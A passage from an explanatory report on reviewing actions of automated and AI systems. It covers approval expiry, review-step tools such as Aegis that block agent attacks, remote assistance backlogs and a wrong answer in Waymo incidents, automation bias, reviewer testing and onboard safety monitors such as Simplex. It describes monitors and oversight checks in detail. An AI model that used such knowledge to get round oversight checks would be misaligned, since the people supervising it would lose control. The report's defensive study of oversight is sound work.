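If the pump now applies the approved 300 g an hour, the dose will be 300 / 120 = 2.5 mg per litre, which is above the works' ceiling. The approval is still valid for another five minutes, so the system needs to check the flow again immediately before acting. Here the check would show that the increase is no longer necessary, because the old setting of 200 g an hour already gives about 1.7 mg per litre at the lower flow.

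In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) set the expiry time by dividing the distance between the current reading and the limit by the average speed of recent changes, then capping the result. The waterworks can safely add 300 g an hour as long as the flow stays at or above 150 m³ an hour, so at 200 it has a margin of 50. If the flow has recently been changing by about 2 m³ an hour each minute, the approval should last 25 minutes. If it has been changing by 10, the approval should last five minutes. That time runs from the sensor reading at 14:00, not from when the operator pressed the button, so the operator's answer at 14:12 would have come too late.

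This method relies on the near future resembling the recent past, so it cannot predict a failed intake pump. Shraga and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, not a safety certificate. The waterworks needs both an expiry time, to limit how old an approval can get, and a fresh check, to catch sudden changes.

Shraga and colleagues also measured how often verdicts go out of date, using recorded runs of five simulated systems. They applied a fixed rule to each proposed action when it was proposed and again eight control steps later. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in a system that assigns computing jobs and in 48.4% in an IoT network that adjusts its radio links. A step has no fixed length across the five systems, but for a controller that acts every quarter of a second, eight steps take two seconds.

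Those figures include refusals that would later have become approvals. Of the actions that were acceptable at first and went ahead, 3.4% to 24.7% had become unacceptable eight steps later. The expiry method reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. Blocking more actions could produce the same reduction, but in the IoT network the expiry method eliminated stale approvals while matching the average performance of the system without it. The main experiment used the fixed rule as a perfect reviewer, so it measured only the effect of delay, not reviewers' mistakes.

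Several designs for software agents attach conditions to approvals. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the agent's current authority a version number. For example, an order to trade shares may be approved under version 41 and then wait in a queue. If new evidence about the market reduces the agent's trading limit, the version becomes 42 and the system rejects the old order, even though nobody has edited the rules. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) goes further by making each approval valid for a single use and cancelling it if the target, value or state changes.

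The waterworks cannot copy that last condition exactly. A file stays the same until somebody edits it, but a river's flow never stays at exactly 200 m³ an hour for long, so if any change cancelled the approval, the pump would never act on it. The approval should instead specify a range, such as a flow of at least 150 m³ an hour. If the range is too narrow, people will still have to renew the approval often. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests for renewed approval tire people and encourage them to grant broad permissions.

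Even after a fresh check, conditions can change before the system acts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) argues that a program can close this gap only by checking and writing in one indivisible step. A database can do this because it can briefly block other changes, but nobody can stop a river's flow from changing while a pump changes speed. Designers can narrow the gap by putting the last check in the pump's own controller, next to the flow meter, and by repeating it after the action starts.

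They can also word the request so that it still means the same thing when conditions change. If the operator approves 1.5 mg per litre instead of 300 g an hour, the pump can adjust to the flow. When the flow drops to 120 m³ an hour, the pump adds 180 g an hour, and the town receives the dose the operator intended.

### How well the tested systems worked

Qin and colleagues ran the closest test of a review step for a physical device, although entirely in simulation. Their robot arm, mounted on a moving base, went through 1,000 randomised trials, about half of which included an unauthorised action such as entering a forbidden zone. The system blocked an average of 96.2% of these actions, compared with 59.5% for fixed rules that ignored context. In a breakdown of the results, the system blocked 490 unauthorised actions, missed 17, and blocked none of the 493 authorised ones.

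Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the checks. The 17 missed actions are consistent with this proof because they passed the checks, and the proof does not establish that the rules are right. The researchers attribute the absence of false rejections to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect false rejections in real use.

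In a separate comparison, removing the human approval requirement lowered the share of blocked actions from 97.2% to 79.3%. This shows that the system stops an action when a required approval is missing. The comparison did not measure how well people review requests, because the "human" answers were random signals.

Some dangers arise only after an action has been soundly approved, for example when somebody walks up to a moving robot. The system kept monitoring actions after they started and detected 61.3% of the violations that arose, but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. These rates depend heavily on detection probabilities that the researchers chose in advance, so they are poor predictions of what a real robot would detect. They still illustrate why a device needs checks during an action as well as before it.

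*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a working review step for software agents. Aegis checks each call an agent makes to an outside tool, such as a database query, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, blocking all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

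The reported delays are short:

| System | What the timing covers | Typical delay | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Two rule checks inside one program | 0.47 microseconds (mean) | 0.72 microseconds (99th percentile) |
| Fatmi | Standardising, checking and recording a request on one workstation | 2.24 milliseconds (median) | 9.61 milliseconds (95th percentile) |
| Nian and colleagues | The whole check, including a request over a web connection | 8.3 milliseconds (median) | 23.1 milliseconds (99th percentile) |

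The differences mostly reflect what each team timed. Qin and colleagues estimate that sending messages through ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, would add 100 to 500 microseconds to each call. None of the figures includes the time a person takes to answer. The waterworks operator took eleven minutes, about 80,000 times as long as the typical Aegis check. The delay from the checking software therefore hardly matters for decisions that can wait.

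The low overhead should carry over to physical devices, and so should the basic design of a single route to the actuator, a fixed request form and approvals that each apply to one action. The error rates probably won't carry over, because Aegis looks for signs of danger, such as a malicious command, in the text of a call. The text of a request for 300 g of chlorine an hour is the same whether the flow is 200 or 120. A reviewer of physical actions also depends on sensors that can drift and actuators that can stick. Nian and colleagues say that agents with physical effects may raise requirements that their framework does not cover. They also developed the tools they tested, as did Fatmi and Qin and colleagues.

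Some devices do not produce separate proposals. Qin and colleagues note that their approach does not fit AI models that turn camera images directly into continuous movement. For such a device, a reviewer can approve limits on speed or working area in advance, but not each movement.

### Choosing the reviewer

The table compares four possible reviewers for a device like the waterworks controller. The ratings are rough, and a particular reviewer may do better or worse than its rating.

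| Reviewer | Speed | Competence | Independence | Likely shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | Milliseconds | Exact in cases its authors foresaw, poor in others | Depends on who can change the rules | The device's sensors, the authors' assumptions |
| Second AI model | Seconds | Can weigh unusual cases, but makes mistakes of its own | Low if the same company supplies both models | Sensors, similar training data |
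| Operator's staff | Minutes, or hours at night | Know the site and its history | Work for the company that bears the cost of delay | The device's display, local habits |
| Independent body | Usually days or longer | Broad experience, less knowledge of the site | High if the company does not choose or pay it | The company's records |

A second model is the most tempting option because it seems to offer judgement without the wait for a person, but it can approve actions that should be blocked. Nian and colleagues put the typical response time of a large language model at 1 to 30 seconds, which is fast enough for chlorine dosing. Shraga and colleagues tested four such models as reviewers, and all four approved some actions that were unacceptable by the time the approvals were used. Some of these approvals had become out of date, and others may have been wrong from the start.

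Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of unsound actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they always miss the same ones.

### Outside auditors and who pays them

The main argument for outside auditors is that employees have a conflict of interest as reviewers. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite reports that Google dismissed internal AI researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal audits also tend to focus on the concerns of customers and regulators, which may differ from those of the people who drink the water but do not buy the controller.

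Outsiders can also notice what official testers overlook. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups until after outside researchers published the Gender Shades audit. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. NIST was already independent of the companies whose products it tested, so this example supports having several outsiders with different interests more than independence alone.

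Outside audits face serious practical objections. Auditors may not get access to the system or its records, and a complex system is expensive to examine. Public regulators often lack the staff to inspect everyone, so they tend to respond to complaints or signs of risk. A private auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to please it. The company may also ignore the findings or use them as advertising. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed 100% accuracy under a civil liberties group's testing method, while legal and ethical objections to its data collection remained.

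These objections are reasons to design the arrangement carefully, but they do not show that a company's own staff would do the job better. Raji and colleagues draw on audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, mainly in the United States. They recommend guaranteed access, clear standards, publication of results, and independence in how auditors are chosen and paid. For example, a regulator could assign auditors to waterworks and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. The cost would remain, but a works could not replace an auditor who finds too many faults.

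The audits that Raji and colleagues discuss examine whole systems and companies, not single decisions before they take effect. An independent body could rarely answer a chlorine request within forty minutes, and keeping qualified staff on call for every small town would be very expensive. Such a body could do more good by setting the dose ceiling and testing the review step itself, for example by checking whether the pump rejects an expired approval and whether the outlet closes when the network is down. It could also approve rare decisions that can wait weeks, such as switching the town's supply to a new disinfectant.

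## Checking that reviewers keep up and answer correctly

A review step can work as designed and still fail because reviewers answer too late or incorrectly. Both happened within a month at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars drive themselves but can send questions to remote assistance staff, who answer without driving the car. These reviewers were outside the car but worked for the company operating it.

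### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks remote assistance to confirm that it may proceed and waits for a reply. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

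According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that the commission's rules count as needing outside help, each lasting at least two minutes. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

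At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 assistants are on duty at any given time for its whole fleet, as CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) puts the fleet at about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 for each assistant. CBS News also reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections awaiting human commands, but SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, says somebody had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times. SFCTA's account fits Waymo's filing better, because about 4% of the 1,593 stops did not end with the car driving on, and 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

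The delays affected people who had never chosen to use a robotaxi. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

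Accounts differ on whether the cars lost contact with the assistants. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that a loss of mobile service had interrupted contact, and CBS News reports that the cars lost communication when the 5G network failed. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, quote a Waymo spokesperson who attributed some delays to the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity". In its blog post and filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections.

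The queue was probably the main cause, since Waymo was best placed to see both the queue and any lost connections, and its filing describes a surge at a particular hour. The timing does not rule out lost connections, though, because a mobile mast running on batteries can also fail hours after the power goes out. The cause matters because extra assistants cannot help a car that has no connection. Engineers can tell the two apart by logging when each request leaves the car, reaches the control room, reaches a person and gets an answer.

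### How a backlog grows

Reviewers can quickly fall behind. In this example, all the figures except the 70 reviewers are assumptions. If each answer takes 20 seconds, one reviewer clears three requests a minute and 70 reviewers clear 210. When 250 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and the next one to arrive waits about 1.9 minutes (400 / 210) before a reviewer looks at it.

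| Requests a minute | Seconds per answer | Backlog after ten minutes | Wait for the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | Few or none | A few seconds |
| 250 | 20 | 400 | 1.9 minutes |
| 400 | 20 | 1,900 | 9 minutes |
| 250 | 30 | 1,100 | 7.9 minutes |

The last row is easy to overlook, but reviewers may slow down just as requests increase, because unusual situations take longer to judge. The backlog also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall from 250 to 150 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 60 a minute, and reviewers need almost seven minutes to clear the 400 requests still waiting. Some of those requests will be out of date by then, and a reviewer who answers them in order may spend time on a junction that has already cleared while another car blocks an ambulance.

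In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require answering requests in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

### Many requests with one cause

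Staffing for the average works well when requests have unrelated causes. Suppose cars send an average of 100 requests a minute, each for a separate reason, such as a badly parked van or a fallen branch. Chance typically moves that count by only about 10 either way (the square root of 100). A team that can answer 210 a minute would appear to have ample spare capacity, and months of ordinary records would support that impression.

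A power cut can make hundreds of cars request confirmation at the same time. If 800 cars were in the affected area and each sent a request every two minutes, reviewers would receive 400 requests a minute, and keeping up would take more than 130 reviewers. The power cut can also reduce how many requests they can answer by damaging the network or putting a control room out of action. Waymo said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and had worked during smaller outages, but this did not show that they would work for a larger fleet in a larger outage.

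Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The arithmetic supports him on one point, that somebody has to decide early when to stop adding to the queue. If a car can safely wait two minutes for an answer that takes 20 seconds, the system can have at most 350 requests waiting. At 250 requests a minute, it would reach that limit in under nine minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That concern is fair, and it is a reason to stop accepting new trips well before the queue reaches its limit.

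Waymo's main remedy is to let the cars decide more by themselves. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context and reduces confirmation requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. Marking a region is a form of prior review, like the farm manager approving a frost rule in the afternoon, because a person checks the shared cause once and hundreds of cars then use the answer.

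Whether it was safe to drop the individual confirmations depends on how often they prevented a mistake. Waymo's account to the commission does not give the share of requests in which an assistant disagreed with the car. The checks mostly caused delay if assistants almost always confirmed the car's plan, but the company has removed a useful safeguard if they corrected one plan in fifty. Its cars may cope well without the confirmations, but the 7,000 crossings don't prove it because some of them had human confirmation.

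### A wrong answer in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on an undivided road to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed.

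An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car then drove past the school bus while its stop arms were still out. So did the vehicle behind the car. There was no crash. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a further federal query in November.

The NTSB released this account in March 2026 as preliminary information and had not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that it could take 12 to 14 months, so a final report may not appear until 2027. The account does not explain what the assistant could see, how long the answer took or why it was wrong.

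The comparison used earlier to sort decisions allowed for two kinds of reviewer error, missing an unsound action and blocking a sound one. In Austin, the reviewer made a third kind. The car was right to wait when it asked for review, and the reviewer released it. Prior review can therefore make a device less safe than it would be if it held its position whenever it was unsure.

One safeguard is to require more evidence for an answer that lets the car move than for one that keeps it waiting. A wrong "No" could have led to a child's death, while a wrong "Yes" would have delayed the Waymo car by perhaps a minute. The system could ask a second assistant before acting on a "No" whenever the car has detected something that looks like a school bus.

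The question is also two questions in one, so "No" might mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. "Is a stop arm extended?" would be clearer, especially if the reviewer could also answer "I can't tell" and the car would then stay where it is.

### Why attentive people approve mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information shows that it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

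Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but even experts who could do the task well followed many of the wrong suggestions.

These radiologists were not under the time pressure a reviewer faces when a robotaxi is waiting at a junction. Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure in a 2024 experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct estimates for wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it appeared to make the effect more severe. Both experiments used medical images, so their percentages do not transfer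 directly to valves or cars.

Habituation is a related problem, in which people respond less to an alarm or request the more often it turns out not to matter. Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a particular kind of object in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the controller at the invented waterworks is right 99 times out of 100, its errors are as rare as the objects in the 1% case. Improving the controller could therefore reduce the share of errors the operator catches, even though the water becomes safer overall.

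On the evidence so far, automation bias is a poor explanation for the Austin error, because the car's question did not recommend an answer. It is a more obvious risk for the San Francisco confirmations, where the assistant had to confirm that a car could proceed. Designers can reduce the risk by having the reviewer answer a factual question, such as whether the signal is dark, before seeing what the device proposes. They then have to include the extra seconds in the queue calculation.

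### What a signature can show

In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 reports on AI systems connected with nursing. They concluded that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not by itself demonstrate effective oversight. Many organisations nevertheless treat a recorded approval as evidence that somebody was in control. Effective control also depends on whether the reviewer has enough information, time, competence and independence, can see what the system is doing, and can in practice interrupt or correct it.

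One system in El Arab and colleagues' review telephoned patients before medical procedures, and a registered nurse had to review and sign off each of its 1,606 calls. The developers estimated from the timing of signatures that preparation took nurses 8.9 minutes, compared with the 20 minutes nurses reported for the usual process. El Arab and colleagues are cautious about the apparent saving because the study had no concurrent comparison group and excluded gaps of 40 minutes or more between signatures. They found that researchers rarely measure the work of reviewing. Anyone planning a review step for a connected device could make the same mistake and count the hours automation saves without subtracting the time spent checking.

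Another system, for hospital reception, asked a nurse to step in only when it detected uncertainty in its own answers. It failed to flag 6 of 40 answers that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. Testing only the nurse would miss this problem, because she was never asked to review those six answers. If a device refers 85% of its unsound proposals and the reviewer catches 80% of those, together they catch 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of the unsound proposals.

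El Arab and colleagues found no study that compared ways of assigning accountability or evaluated what happened after an AI-related error. Their review did not formally assess each report's risk of bias, and several of the reports came from related projects. The conclusion about signatures rests mainly on logic and does not depend on those numbers.

### Testing the review step

**Surge drills** test whether reviewers can keep up. The company replays recorded requests through the real review system at several times the normal rate, while the devices stay parked or run in simulation. A useful drill also disables something that a real emergency might, such as a control room or half of the network connections. The main results are the share of answers that arrive before their deadlines and what the devices do when an answer is late. The company should also report the longest waits, because an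 average can hide them.

A 2025 paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, argues that regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies before a real one occurs. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A drill would show whether the backup staff can start work in time.

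**Planted proposals** test whether reviewers answer correctly. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. At the waterworks, the test program would insert unsound dosing requests among the real ones and tell the operator afterwards. The pump must reject every planted request even if the operator approves it. Planted requests should be rare, because the results of Wolfe and colleagues suggest that operators who expect half the requests to be wrong will perform better in the test than in normal work.

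The company should report the miss rate (unsound proposals approved) and the false-block rate (sound proposals refused) separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide both, as with Voas's program that always returns 0. These rates are 1 − d and f in the earlier cost comparison. The company also needs enough cases to estimate them precisely. If an operator misses 12 of 200 planted errors, the measured miss rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 planted errors with no misses. A small waterworks could take years to plant that many errors without making them too frequent, and would do better to pool results with similar sites.

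**Second readers** answer the same request without seeing the first answer. Disagreements between the two readers reveal ambiguous questions and unclear displays, and planted errors show how many of the first reader's misses the second catches. Suppose two operators each miss 20 of the same 200 planted errors. If their misses were unrelated, about two errors would get past both operators. If 12 get past both, the second operator is catching only 8 of the 20 errors the first missed.

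Checking every request twice would also halve the capacity of Waymo's 70 assistants, from 210 requests a minute to 105 under the assumptions above. A second reviewer therefore makes most sense for answers that permit a dangerous action, and for a random sample of the rest afterwards.

A fourth test deliberately sends wrong answers to the device. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that every company asked claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate". In Austin, however, the car accepted the wrong answer. A car usually requests help because its system is uncertain, so it often has little basis for rejecting the reply. Testing with simulated wrong answers would show how often this last check works, and companies should not rely on it until they have measured it.

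### What the Senate inquiry found

The inquiry came from the office of one senator, Edward Markey, which sent 14 questions in February 2026 to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge in requests for help would overwhelm the staff.

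Waymo was the only company with remote assistants overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. Those overseas need a local driving licence but not a US one. Markey's office argues that this creates a safety risk, because traffic rules differ between countries, and suggests that a missing US licence or a slow connection might have contributed to the Austin error. Neither looks like a strong explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and a short video delay would hardly matter when the bus was standing still with its stop arms out.

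The companies gave average one-way transmission times of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for its domestic assistants and 250 for those overseas. Transmission delay matters more for remote driving, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles an hour, than for answering a question from a stationary car. The office acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Transmission is only a small part of review latency. A 1.9-minute wait in a queue is more than 450 times as long as Waymo's overseas transmission time, so a federal standard covering only the connection would have done little about a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

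Markey's office found no federal standards for the work and asked for clear safety benchmarks. KQED reports that California set a benchmark for a related service, with a state law that required robotaxi companies, by July 2026, to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Anyone can test whether a company meets that limit, although it covers calls from first responders and not questions from the cars.

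### Blaming the reviewer

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. She argues that the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

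The Austin assistant could easily end up in this position. Waymo worded the question, let one answer release the car, and chose what the assistant would see and how much other work the assistant had. The assistant probably controlled none of these decisions, and they are left out if the report says only that the car stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer. El Arab and colleagues raise the same concern about nurses, who may remain answerable for AI output that they lack the information or authority to control, but they note that none of the studies they reviewed showed this happening.

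Reviewers can reasonably be held responsible for some wrong answers, because review may become a formality if nobody is answerable for a careless approval. An assistant who had a clear view of the flashing lights and plenty of time should have to explain a wrong answer. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the Austin assistant had a clear view or plenty of time.

Test results can make this judgement fairer. Suppose that assistants in a drill miss 30% of extended stop arms when they have five seconds and a grainy picture. The company then knows to expect a similar error rate in real work, and it is responsible if it keeps those conditions. If trained colleagues catch 99% under the same conditions, it is more reasonable to ask an assistant who misses one what went wrong. A company that has never run the test cannot tell these cases apart, so it has a weak basis for blaming the assistant.

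## Designing for decisions that cannot wait

Better staffing can cut the wait for a reviewer's answer from minutes to seconds, but some decisions must be made in less than one second. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). If the car immediately brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops in 7.6² / (2 × 7), or about 4 m. If it keeps going while it waits two seconds for an outside reviewer's answer, it would cover about 15 m in that time, so it hits the pedestrian before the answer arrives.

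To stop in time, the car has to start braking within about 0.77 seconds ((10 − 4.1) / 7.6). Waymo's average transmission time to its assistants in the US is 0.15 seconds each way, so a question and its answer would take 0.3 seconds to transmit. Nobody can reliably make sense of an unfamiliar street and reply in the remaining half-second. A remote computer might respond in time, but braking would then depend on a mobile connection.

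| Speed | Distance to stop at 7 m/s² | Extra distance during a 0.1 s onboard check | Extra distance during a 0.3 s network round trip | Extra distance during a 2 s wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 4 m | 0.8 m | 2.3 m | 15 m |
| 30 mph | 13 m | 1.3 m | 4 m | 27 m |
| 45 mph | 29 m | 2 m | 6 m | 40 m |

A car that has already stopped can request confirmation, as Waymo's cars did at dark traffic signals. For a moving car, designers can instead have outsiders approve the rules before the car goes on the road, and they can build in a checker that works within the decision's deadline.

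### Approving the rules before release

Before release, an outside approver can examine the rules the car will apply and its operating limits, such as the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. The approver can also examine the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Britain has written this kind of approval into law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and that feature can do so "safely and legally". According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards, authorisation determines whether it may drive itself, and regulators then monitor it in use. The law assigns responsibility in advance by requiring a regulated body to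 ensure that an authorised vehicle continues to pass the test.

The same document proposes ten safety principles for applying the test. For example, a car should respond safely to emergency services, drive itself only within the limits it was designed for, and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. The overall standard is a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the average because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard for machines, since they never get tired, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one.

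The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because small early fleets cannot supply enough data. The problem is even greater for individual safety functions. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists a limit of one failure per 100 million hours for the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard. To show with 95% confidence that a function meets this limit, using driving alone, a fleet would have to drive for about 300 million hours without a failure. That would take 3,000 cars more than 11 years of driving day and night, and a software update could make the result obsolete.

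Approvers therefore have to rely partly on arguments about how the car works. The draft principles are a weak guide here, because "contextually appropriate action" does not specify how much distance a car should keep. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology industry's trade body, supports the principles but asks for further guidance.

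Much of the British system is not yet running. The consultation on the principles was due to close in September 2026, and Parliament must approve their final version. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the legal basis for self-driving taxi and bus services has taken effect. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

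The UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, show that their test methods are credible, and keep monitoring performance after release. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these processes and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets approvers consider situations that no standard test covers, but they need the skill and independence to challenge the safety case, because the manufacturer writes it.

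Draft Regulation No. 185, on vehicle approval, will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object (United Nations, 2026). It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month. The regulation would not create an approval step in the United States, which has not joined the treaty and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

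Advance approval can address only the problems that somebody thinks to ask about. An approver considering a single Waymo car at a junction with its traffic lights out would probably have accepted the car's rule for requesting confirmation. The approver would have had to ask what happens when hundreds of cars apply the rule at once to foresee the backlog of requests in San Francisco.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

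An onboard monitor is a separate checker inside the device that can veto or replace an action within the deadline. One influential design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In a car, it could work like this:

1. The complex controller, here an AI driver, proposes what to do for the next tenth of a second.
2. A simple controller has its own action ready, here braking in a straight line at 7 m/s². Engineers verify this controller thoroughly and calculate its recovery region, meaning all the states from which it can still keep the car safe.
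3. A switching rule predicts where the proposal would leave the car at the next check. If the car would still be inside the recovery region, the proposal goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over until the car is well inside the region again.

Suppose the car is approaching a stopped lorry at 15 m/s. The simple controller needs 15² / (2 × 7), or 16.1 m, to stop. The car also covers 1.5 m between checks, so the simple controller has to take over once the gap falls below 17.6 m. If the rule were based only on the present gap, the AI driver could stay in control at 16.2 m, and a tenth of a second later there would be too little room to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the threshold rises by another 3 m.

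With this design, engineers only have to prove that the simple controller and switching rule work when the measurements are accurate, which is a much smaller job than proving that the AI driver is safe. An approver can then concentrate on those parts, and the manufacturer can update the AI driver without redoing the whole proof.

A less capable simple controller restricts the whole system more. If it could brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 28.1 m to stop and would have to interrupt the AI driver much earlier. The controller also needs a safe state to bring the car to. Stopping is usually reasonable on a quiet street, but the controller needs a different plan for a railway crossing.

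The complex controller might also fail to answer in time. *Savvy*, a 2024 position paper by Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, proposes giving each driving task two time limits. The AI has until the first to give its best answer, even if it is rough. If it misses that limit, a simpler module has until the second to make the car safe. In the paper's example of an elephant in the road, recognising an obstacle early is more useful than identifying the elephant just before hitting it. The researchers had not yet tested the design, but the principle is sound because the car often needs to brake for an object whatever it is.

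### Working out a safe following distance

A switching rule needs numbers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, supplies formulas for several traffic situations. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

**d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)**

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the lead car's speed, and ρ is the following car's response time. During that time, a is the following car's maximum acceleration, and b is the minimum braking it is guaranteed to apply afterward. B is the lead car's assumed maximum braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

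Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The calculation has four parts:

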